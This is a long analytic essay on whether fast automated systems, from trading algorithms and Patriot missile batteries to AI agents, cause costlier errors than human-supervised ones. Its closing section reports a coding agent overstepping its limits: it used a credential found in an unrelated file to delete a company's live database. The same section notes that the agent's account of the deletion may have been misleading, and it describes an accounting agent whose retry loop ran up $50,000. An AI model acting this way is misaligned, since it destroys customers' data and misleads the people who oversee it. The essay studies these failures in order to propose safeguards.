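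Fund managers may have suffered for longer. Every week from the crash to September, investors took more money out of equity mutual funds than they put in, and brokers told the SEC that individuals were trading less. Schapiro acknowledged that there could be other reasons, and the European debt crisis was an obvious one.

### The cancelled trades

After the crash, the exchanges cancelled the more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. This helped the sellers who had received the worst prices, but the fixed cutoff treated people with similar losses differently. For a share that traded at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16. Someone whose stop-loss order sold the share at $15 got it back, while someone who sold at $17 lost $23 and had no remedy. Schapiro told Marketplace that many investors who had sold at unreasonably low prices got no help from the exchanges.

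Buyers, by contrast, were better off paying $17 than $15, because those who paid $17 kept a share that was soon worth about $40 again, while those who paid $15 had to give it up. A buyer who had already resold could end up worse off than if they had never traded. Suppose a trader bought at $15 and sold at $30 a few minutes later. The exchange cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, because $30 was well above the cutoff. The trader now owed a share they didn't own and had to buy one at about $40, so an apparent gain of $15 became a loss of about $10.

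A trader who knows that trades can be cancelled has a good reason not to buy in the next crash, when the market most needs buyers. The preliminary findings called for more consistent and predictable rules on cancelling trades, and by September the exchanges had proposed some. The cancellations also removed the largest gains available to anyone hoping to benefit from other people's accidents. Investors who had left orders to buy at a few cents in case of a crash got nothing. Most of those who gained from Knight's mistake two years later kept their gains.

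### Did waiting or buying pay?

An investor who did nothing between 2:32 and 3:08 ended up roughly where they started. They did better than investors who sold in a panic, but gained no advantage over the high-frequency traders, who made money during the crash.

An E-mini contract bought at the lowest price during the crash gained about $3,300 in 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term buyers took some of the contracts for sale, particularly once the recovery began. But a mixed group that they call Opportunistic Traders, which probably included many arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess. The study's appendix labels the most active members of this group "High Frequency Arbitragers". They bought heavily during the crash, so fast traders probably made a good part of these gains as well. The records don't show which accounts had a person approving trades.

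A careful person would have found it hard to buy in time. By Schapiro's account, the main share indexes regained almost everything within 90 seconds of the bottom. E-minis took longer, but in both markets a buyer first had to decide that the fall was a malfunction and not the start of a financial crisis, which was hard to tell with Greece close to default. Early rumours blamed a mistyped order, and regulators did not report until 18 May that they had found no evidence of one, so anyone who waited for a reliable explanation missed the opportunity.

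Slowing down didn't clearly help the New York Stock Exchange either. When a share's price moved too fast, its system slowed or paused trading in that share to let more buyers arrive. Other exchanges continued at full speed, and brokers could send their orders there instead. Some people told regulators that the pauses had calmed prices, while others said they had pushed sellers towards markets with even fewer buyers. After the crash, the exchanges agreed with the SEC to test a rule that paused trading in a share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Under that rule, a person has time to work out what a share is worth before buying it, because faster traders have to wait too.

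## How often do automated traders make ruinous errors, compared with human ones?

Knight Capital's loss and the Flash Crash are famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often automated trading goes badly wrong. Comparing automated with manual trading would require counts of accidents and of opportunities for accidents in both, and nobody appears to have published all of these. The partial figures show that automated trading firms commonly have accidents, but not that they have more than human traders do. In the best-documented cases, the losses from automated and manual trading overlap in size, and several cases involved both human and machine errors.

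### What the counts cover

The most useful figures come from the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), for which researchers interviewed more than 30 technology suppliers, brokers, trading firms and exchanges. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. So had every exchange and two of the four clearing brokers, which are financially responsible for their customers' trades. The researchers had expected fewer and found no clear pattern in the causes.

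These figures count firms that had ever had an accident, so a firm with one harmless incident in ten years counts the same as a firm with one every month. They also leave out losses. The firms were still in business when the researchers spoke to them, so none of these accidents had ruined the firm that described it.

Haste explains some of the accidents. Most of the firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies, because every check delays an order slightly. A few could alter old code and have it trading within minutes. One firm added checks after an algorithm ran out of control, then had a second runaway because the fix for the first bug had introduced another. An automatic limit like the one Knight lacked takes almost no time by human standards, but firms competing over microseconds may still leave it out. An exchange can avoid this problem by running the checks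 itself, because that delays every firm equally.

No comparable survey covers human traders. According to the Chicago Fed, until the early 2000s people took most American exchange orders by phone, wrote them down and passed them on, and each person could catch mistakes. Some errors still got through, but the Chicago Fed doesn't say how many. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* says that mistaken orders of all sizes happen every day, but it groups typing errors with technical faults. The exchange's monitoring system produced more than 100 alerts a day, but these covered any unusual trading.

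The comparison also depends on whether disasters are counted per order or per year. Knight made about four million trades a day, or a billion a year, while a trader who types 100 orders a day enters about 25,000 a year. If each had one disaster a year, Knight's system would be 40,000 times safer per order but no safer per year. The yearly rate matters more for the argument about slower actors, because a firm that loses all its capital fails however many orders it handled correctly.

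Regulators have since concentrated on firms' controls. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinated a review of the checks that firms run before sending an order. Most firms had such checks, but Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that practice varied and was not always robust. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses in testing and in how firms put new software into use, the same kinds of weakness that hurt Knight. But a firm with weak controls may go years without an accident, so these findings don't measure how often accidents happen.

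People's errors would be hard to separate from machines' even in a full count. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA said in February 2026 guidance that it treats trading as algorithmic if a program sets any part of the order other than where to send it, even when a person intervenes. Under this definition, many typing mistakes would count as algorithmic trading accidents.

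### Two software accidents in one week

On 16 August 2013, a new program at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities mistakenly sent buy orders for 23.4 billion yuan of shares. It bought 7.27 billion yuan's worth, about $1.2 billion, in two minutes, and Shanghai's main share index jumped nearly 6 percent. The Shanghai Stock Exchange traced the orders to Everbright at 11:06, about a minute after they began. Its staff phoned the firm at 11:07, after the buying had ended, and reached people who were out of the office or didn't know what had happened. None of the orders broke the exchange's rules on price or size, and the exchange let the trades stand.

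The Chinese regulator found no human error and blamed the design of Everbright's software and the firm's risk controls. Early reports had blamed a trader for typing three billion shares instead of 30 million, as the South China Morning Post recounted. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that Everbright had begun designing the program only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. The department that ran it had never been part of the firm's risk control system.

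At that day's closing prices, Everbright had a paper loss of about 194 million yuan, or $32 million. The firm took three hours to tell the public what had happened. That day it sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and bet on a fall in the index with 7,130 futures contracts, WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* reports. The regulator treated the trades made before the announcement as insider trading. It confiscated 87 million yuan of profit and added a fine of five times that amount, according to *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013). The penalties, for decisions that managers had time to think about, totaled 523 million yuan, 2.7 times the paper loss.

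Everbright's profit for the first nine months of 2013 was 47 percent lower than a year earlier, and the regulator indefinitely barred it from most trading on its own account. The firm survived and proposed dividends of 1.3 billion yuan for 2025 (Everbright Securities, 2026).

Four days after Everbright's accident, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned conditional options orders into live orders priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in under an hour, before regular trading began. Within minutes of the opening, other traders had accepted orders for about 1.5 million contracts. Goldman had automatic blocks that stopped outgoing orders when there were too many, but an employee lifted several of the blocks that day. The SEC found that staff responsible for the blocks didn't fully understand the firm's policies on them.

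Goldman lost $38 million, but it could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The exchanges' rules on obvious errors saved Goldman more than 90 percent of the possible loss and took the same amount away from the traders on the other side.

### HanMag and the firm that kept the money

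HanMag Securities, a Korean broker, had no such protection. On the morning of 12 December 2013, an employee of its software supplier entered a division by zero in the settings of its options trading program, which needed the number of days left divided by 365 to calculate interest. The program then automatically sent orders based on that setting, so the accident began with a human error that automated trading spread.

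HanMag's program normally calculated the highest price it should pay and the lowest it should accept. The mistake removed both limits, and the program followed the latest trades and the best offers from other traders. One option could be sold for 32.5 points or bought for 34.55, but the program offered to sell it for 0.51 or buy it for 62.65, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, about $44 million, and went bankrupt.

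Most of the firms that had gained gave the money back, but Cassia Capital, a Singapore company, kept about 36 billion won, more than three-quarters of HanMag's loss. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee sued for 10 billion won of it, arguing that Cassia had set a trap by leaving about 100 orders at prices no one would accept except by mistake.

The Supreme Court of Korea (2023) let Cassia keep the money because it saw too little evidence that Cassia had known about HanMag's mistake and exploited it. Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened, and it had quoted prices in the same way on the days before and after. The court also accepted that traders can have ordinary reasons for dealing in options that are unlikely to pay out.

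Cassia's profit is better evidence for the argument about slower actors than anything in Knight's case. Much of it came from orders that were already waiting when the accident happened, and a trader who approved every order by hand could in principle have placed some of them. But Cassia doesn't seem to have worked that way, since the court thought the orders it sent after the opening probably came from software similar to HanMag's. The strategy also depends on the exchange letting the trades stand, and American exchanges took back many of the gains from Goldman's mistake, as they had after the Flash Crash.

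### Mistakes at the keyboard

A person can do as much damage with one order as a program does with thousands. The Shanghai exchange lists two examples from 2005. At Fubon Securities in Taiwan, a trader read an order for 80 million Taiwan dollars as 8 billion and bought 282 stocks at the highest price allowed. At Mizuho Securities in Japan, a trader meant to sell one share of J-COM for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. At the intended price, those shares would have been worth 372 billion yen, more than $3 billion, though Mizuho lost less than that. In both cases the trades stood and the firm had to bear the cost.

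In terms of the damage potential formula, these traders took very few wrong actions, but each did enormous harm. Everbright's program took thousands of wrong actions, each of which looked normal.

Regulators have described a more recent mistake at Citigroup's London business in much more detail. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the box for the number of units. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a window showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adds that 65 of the warnings were blocks that a trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest. A second window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

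Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order before any trading began. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that was supposed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, and further automatic controls suspended $163 billion of that. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order 14 minutes after entering it, by which time the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £62 million.

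The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass on any of the 284 alerts it received. Another team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. A fixed limit on total order size would have stopped the whole sale. The London desk had no such limit, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

This trade needed human approval twice and got it both times. Automatic blocks and the slow pace of the selling limited the loss. At Everbright's pace, the program would have sold about $8 billion of shares in those 14 minutes instead of $1.4 billion. The comparison supports Scharre's view that speed increases the potential damage, even though a person made the original mistake.

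The PRA also describes earlier errors at the same business. In May 2021, a software bug generated about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and more than a million in total. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's own monitors did, because the bug had also disabled the control that should have alerted them. In May 2018, staff handling a rejected order by hand sent part of a purchase to the exchange without the matching sale, which cost $2.7 million. The PRA gives no loss figure for the 2021 bug, so we can't tell from these errors whether people or programs cost Citigroup more. We also can't estimate how often either makes such errors from a handful of examples that a regulator chose.

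The trading losses at Everbright, Goldman, HanMag and Citigroup were all between about $32 million and $48 million, whether software or a person caused the error. Only HanMag's loss was ruinous. Goldman and Citigroup could absorb theirs, and Goldman also had most of its loss reversed. A firm's capital and its exchange's rules therefore mattered more to its survival than the source of the error. Knight lost about ten times as much as any of these firms, which is consistent with the idea that fast systems cause larger losses in the worst cases. But one case is little evidence for a general rule, and Mizuho's order shows that a typing mistake can also create a position worth billions.

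### What speed earns in normal times

Rosenblatt Securities, a firm that researches the industry, estimated that high-frequency traders' combined profits fell from $5 billion in 2009 to $1 billion in 2012. The American think tank Third Way cites this estimate in *The Need For Speed* and says the business had become more competitive. Calmer markets and lower trading volumes probably contributed too.

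Knight's loss in 2012 was nearly half as large as the whole industry's estimated profit that year. It would have been less than a tenth of the industry's profit in 2009. An accident of the same size therefore matters much more once competition has reduced the profits from speed. But annual profits fell by $4 billion between 2009 and 2012, almost nine times Knight's loss. Fast firms seem to have lost far more of their speed advantage to competition with each other and to quiet markets than to accidents.

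Profit figures can also make speed look safer than it is, because they often cover only the firms that survived (survivorship bias). Suppose that 100 firms each earn $20 million in a normal year, and that each has a 5 percent chance of an accident that costs it $200 million and closes it. In an average year, 95 firms earn a total of $1.9 billion and five lose a total of $1 billion, so the average profit across all 100 is $9 million. Someone who studies only the 95 survivors finds an average of $20 million and no accidents. Lists of famous accidents make accidents look too common, because they leave out the firms that never had one.

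One firm's long record of profitable days is weak evidence for a related reason. A record of 1,000 trading days covers about four years. A firm that could expect a ruinous accident once every 20 years would have an 82 percent chance of getting through four years without one, and even a firm that could expect one every 16 months would have about a 5 percent chance. Four good years can therefore rule out very frequent disasters, but they are almost no evidence against rare ones. The fault in Knight's router, for example, did no damage for seven years.

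## What do friendly-fire shootdowns show about autonomous weapons?

Like trading firms, air defence crews must choose between acting fast and checking first, but a mistaken missile strike can't be cancelled the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The best-documented accidents involve Patriot, an American air defence system whose units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People had some control over both shots, so the cases are better evidence about whether human checks prevent accidents than about what a fully autonomous weapon would do.

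### How Patriot chooses a target

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its software classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). Friendly aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, whose signal should keep the battery from firing on them. The crew combines this information with whatever else it knows and applies its rules on when it may fire.

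*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes for a Patriot missile battery. In semi-automatic mode, the battery won't fire until an operator authorises the shot, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. An engineer from the main contractor told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. False alarms mattered less for Safeguard because it would have fired only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

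In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army came home too confident in the automatic mode, then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army didn't act on it.

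### Two aircraft and a radar

On 23 March 2003 (Scharre gives the 24th), a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The identification equipment that should have exposed the mistake also failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). They accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. Scharre says the battery was in semi-automatic mode, with a person approving the shot, but Hawley attributes both of the 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. This leaves some doubt about how much the crew actually decided.

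On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, killing no one. A person chose this target, but the pilot had good reason to be afraid. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots already feared flying near them, and a Patriot had just killed two airmen.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any further shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

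With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot's newest interceptor steers itself with its own seeker at the end of its flight, and Hawley thinks the seeker simply found an aircraft that was in the wrong place. Scharre is more cautious and says that investigators never settled why the missile hit that aircraft. Commanders had introduced the standby rule as a human check, and an officer following it gave the order that launched the missile.

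Bad software alone would not have caused either shootdown. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment performed very poorly and that the same problem had appeared in many training exercises. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking, and a culture of "trusting the system without question".

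The Patriot's error rate looks much worse as a share of engagements than as a share of friendly flights. By Scharre's count, Patriots engaged 11 targets in the invasion, and two of them were friendly, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. (Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently because he includes the F-16.) But allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot batteries, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. These rare errors made up nearly a fifth of engagements because there were so many friendly flights and so few real missiles to shoot at.

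### Did people keep the errors from multiplying?

Scharre accepts that people failed to prevent either shootdown, but he argues that they kept the errors from multiplying by taking back control once they saw that Patriot was not working properly. If no one had been able to halt it, he argues, the same system could have shot down far more aircraft. A flaw shared by many autonomous weapons could lead to mass fratricide, with large numbers of them attacking their own side until they ran out of ammunition.

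The record partly supports him. Commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion.

In the Patriot cases, commanders stopped the errors between accidents, and the crews at the consoles stopped none. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. If he is right, the crew could not have acted as a fail-safe. A headquarters can also shut down an autonomous weapon, provided it can see what the weapon has done and still communicate with it. The Patriot cases therefore show the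 value of being able to stop a weapon more clearly than the value of approving each shot.

It is also unclear how many more aircraft the Patriots would have shot down if nobody had intervened. Scharre thinks the conditions behind the F/A-18 shootdown were too rare to be likely to recur, although he expects that those behind the Tornado shootdown would have recurred. The Patriots shot down two aircraft in the first two weeks. At that rate, they would have shot down about four more in the four weeks before major combat ended. Four could be too low, because the Patriots might have made more errors if nobody had been able to veto their choices. Even so, the error rate would have to be much higher to cause anything like mass fratricide.

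A more plausible route to mass fratricide is a fault that affects many weapons at once, such as a bad software update or a successful hack. Scharre argues that people have some natural protection against this. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for an enemy trick, whereas a hacked weapon will carry it out. The reasoning is sound, and it follows from the earlier point that identical systems share their flaws. But nothing like this happened with Patriot, so the case for expecting mass fratricide is based on how such weapons work, not on an example.

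CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, was less concerned than Scharre and judged in 2018 that the practical risk from autonomy was low. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both used some drones that can follow a target without a pilot, but there still seems to be no well-documented public case of one autonomously attacking its own side. This only weakly supports CNA's judgment, because an army has good reasons to keep such an accident secret, and wreckage may not reveal whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Most drones in that war have also had human pilots, so autonomous ones have had fewer chances to go wrong.

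### Why supervision failed

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The longer it works, the less they check it, and when it does go wrong they don't have the time they need to work out what is happening. Running the machine also teaches them less than doing the job themselves would, so they may need more training than the crews of older systems.

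Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An army that officially requires human checks can therefore still have the same kinds of accidents as an autonomous one. This is a problem for the claim that human checks avert accidents, because rivals, and perhaps the army itself, can't easily tell whether the checks work.

After 2003, the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it barely lengthened the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. When Hawley wrote in 2017, crews were still making errors like those of 2003 in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from the script.

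He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, though, because crews can trust the machine too little as well as too much. If an enemy launches many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on checking each one will be overwhelmed, and missiles will get through.

### Faults that began with the contractor

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, looks for the causes much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. It has usually used the waterfall method, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Soldiers first use it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The crews were given the panel anyway because the Army had already paid for it.

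On this account, the Tornado shootdown was not really a normal accident, because the Army had seen both the misclassification and the identification failures before. Scharre and Hawley each call both shootdowns normal accidents. Ding grants that the term fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, because it would have been hard to predict that Patriot radars working close together would create false missile tracks. Ding seems to be right. The distinction matters because an army could have fixed a known fault without slowing its weapons down.

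Ding's contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which the US Air Force planned with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The unit had worked in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights exceeded what the program could handle, the engineers fixed it within 12 hours. This was one 17-day operation, and a flight planning tool is much less dangerous than a missile battery, so the case doesn't show that the same method would have saved the Tornado. But if Ding is even partly right, an army that buys flawed software will have accidents whether or not a person approves each shot. A faster rival that develops its software better could have fewer accidents and keep its speed advantage, as Knight Capital could have done with a second technician.

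### When people chose the target

The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The incident shows what can go wrong when people decide whether to fire, though it wasn't friendly fire because the victims were civilians. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, and fired two missiles only four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

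Congress and the Navy mostly blamed human error under stress, but Ding again points to the software. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive numbers in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display of whether altitude was rising or falling. Another possible explanation is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would then have got that of a plane that really was descending.

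In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy was trying to intercept missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

The United States lost three more fighters, all F-15Es, over Kuwait at the start of its war with Iran in 2026. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data that list them as destroyed by friendly fire. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributes the fire to Kuwait, and the network reported that all six crew members ejected safely. It is less clear what kind of weapon fired, or whether a person or a program selected the targets, so the case isn't yet evidence for or against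 human control.

The most recent loss is an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026; its pilot survived. The American command for the region attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). This finding is preliminary, and the command did not name the type of aircraft or say how its crew had chosen the target. The New York Times reported a leading theory that a second F-16 had fired, possibly while aiming at an Iranian cruise missile (DeCamp, 2026, *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*). If the theory holds, a pilot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot software did in 2003.

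These cases weaken the idea that a force that keeps human checks avoids the accidents an autonomous rival suffers. The United States has lost five fighters to friendly fire in two years, and no public finding attributes any of the losses to a weapon acting without human approval. The cases don't show that people are worse than machines at choosing targets, because nobody has counted how often each had the chance to shoot at a friend. People make most of the decisions in war, so they would have most of the accidents even if they were more careful.

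### When the check worked

The usual example of a person catching a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a malfunction rather than an American missile attack. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Petrov's orders were to report any attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, at a time when some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for a surprise attack. Scharre is cautious about what would have followed, since nobody knows how those superiors would have treated the warning, and others after Petrov could still have stopped a war. But a machine programmed to follow his orders would have reported the attack.

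In another of Scharre's examples, a person had much less time. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E used a bomb's camera to guide it towards what they had been told was a Serbian radar. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and seemed to show a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

These checks seem to have worked where the Patriot crew's failed because Petrov and the F-15E crew had evidence of their own. Petrov knew that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and the weapons officer could see the building. The Patriot crew had a label on a screen and a failed friend-or-foe signal, and they had been trained to trust the label. Time alone can't explain the difference, since they had about a minute. A person who has only the machine's output to go on can delay a shot but has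 little basis for refusing it.

Some systems try to combine the strengths of automation and human judgment. The American C-RAM system defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its software marks zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, and a person then confirms that each target is a rocket or shell and that the area is clear. The software tracks the aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator is there to handle situations the designers didn't expect. Scharre considers this the best arrangement in principle, but he gives no accident figures for it. It also works only when the operator has at least a few seconds to decide. He compares the problem to fast chess, where a human partner is now useless or even harmful to a computer because there's no time to think.

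### Did the enemy gain?

A rival benefits from friendly fire only if the losses affect the war. Scharre says the Patriot shootdowns did not change the course of the war. Iraq was far too weak to exploit the loss of two aircraft.

Iraq might have gained more from the American reaction to the shootdowns than from the loss of the aircraft. Once Patriot crews needed the Air Force's permission for every shot, they often couldn't have got it in time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had had more to launch, more people could have died because of the extra human check than died from the errors that prompted it. An accident can therefore help a fast actor's rivals by making it slow, a gain that isn't included in the count of destroyed aircraft.

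Iraq did gain directly from a Patriot failure in 1991, when the system missed a real target, but only in the last days of a war that Iraq was losing. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, and a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud. Ding recounts that the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists already had a fix but gave it low priority, because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long.

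Iran has had more to gain from friendly fire. It shot down its first American fighter of the 2026 war, an F-15E, on 3 April, according to Manila Bulletin's *US military jets hit in Iran war are the first shot down* (2026). Friendly fire had destroyed three other F-15Es by then. But their crews survived, and one of the pilots who ejected over Kuwait was flying the F-15E that Iran shot down a month later. American forces were still bombing Iran's coast in December.

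Iran may also have helped to cause the December loss, because the F-16 went down after a series of Iranian drone and missile launches that American pilots were trying to stop. An Iranian military spokesman then presented the shootdown as the act of a "desperate and exhausted" enemy. Iran only had to keep attacking while the Americans made mistakes, and did not need to check its own weapons more carefully than they checked theirs.

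## Do AI agents that act without approval make costlier errors?

An AI agent with broad enough access can do damage in minutes that takes a company days to repair. Several agents did so in 2025 and 2026 with no attacker involved. These accidents show how agents that act without approval can do harm, but not that they cost more overall than supervised ones. For everyday mistakes, data from programmers suggest that a company can produce much more work with AI, and have people check less of it, without having to undo a larger share. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. It probably works better when companies require it only for the few actions that can't be undone.

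### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

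The agent was doing a routine job in a separate test system when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed a token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also be used to delete stored data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume.

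The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, too late to stop it. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

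Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS got all its data back. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the repair work, which must have been painful for a small company, but it was much less than the first reports implied.

Several simple safeguards would have prevented the accident. Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and tokens that work only for the current task. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but admits that its website didn't make the option obvious. The website also delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, while Railway's API, the interface that programs use, deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. This may be the best of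 the fixes, because it works even if nobody notices the mistake until after the command is sent.

Railway could have added the delay sooner. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee answered that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. It isn't clear whether an agent or a person sent the command, but customers were already losing data because of the missing delay.

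A person approving each of the agent's steps might have prevented the deletion, though not certainly. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This may not be the real reason, since Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. But a busy reviewer could easily have made the same guess, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the reviewer would have had little information beyond what the machine displayed.

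### A loop that cost $50,000

Unlike the single command that caused the damage at PocketOS, an accounting agent at a global financial company caused damage through repeated actions. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in some detail.

The company, which Churchill doesn't name, had asked the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change live billing databases. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record that contained a corrupted empty value, and the agent kept trying to correct the error. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had noted more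 generally that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

This accident fits the damage potential formula closely. Each call cost about $3.30, but the agent made at least 250 a minute. Churchill recommends a limit that the software checks before every paid call, so that the agent stops and alerts a person when it reaches the limit. With a limit of 200 calls, the loop would have cost about $670.

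An alert based on spending would have come too late. Amazon's cloud logs an action within minutes, but the cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later (InfoQ, 2026). At the accounting agent's pace, a company that waited for the billing data would have lost about $1.2 million.

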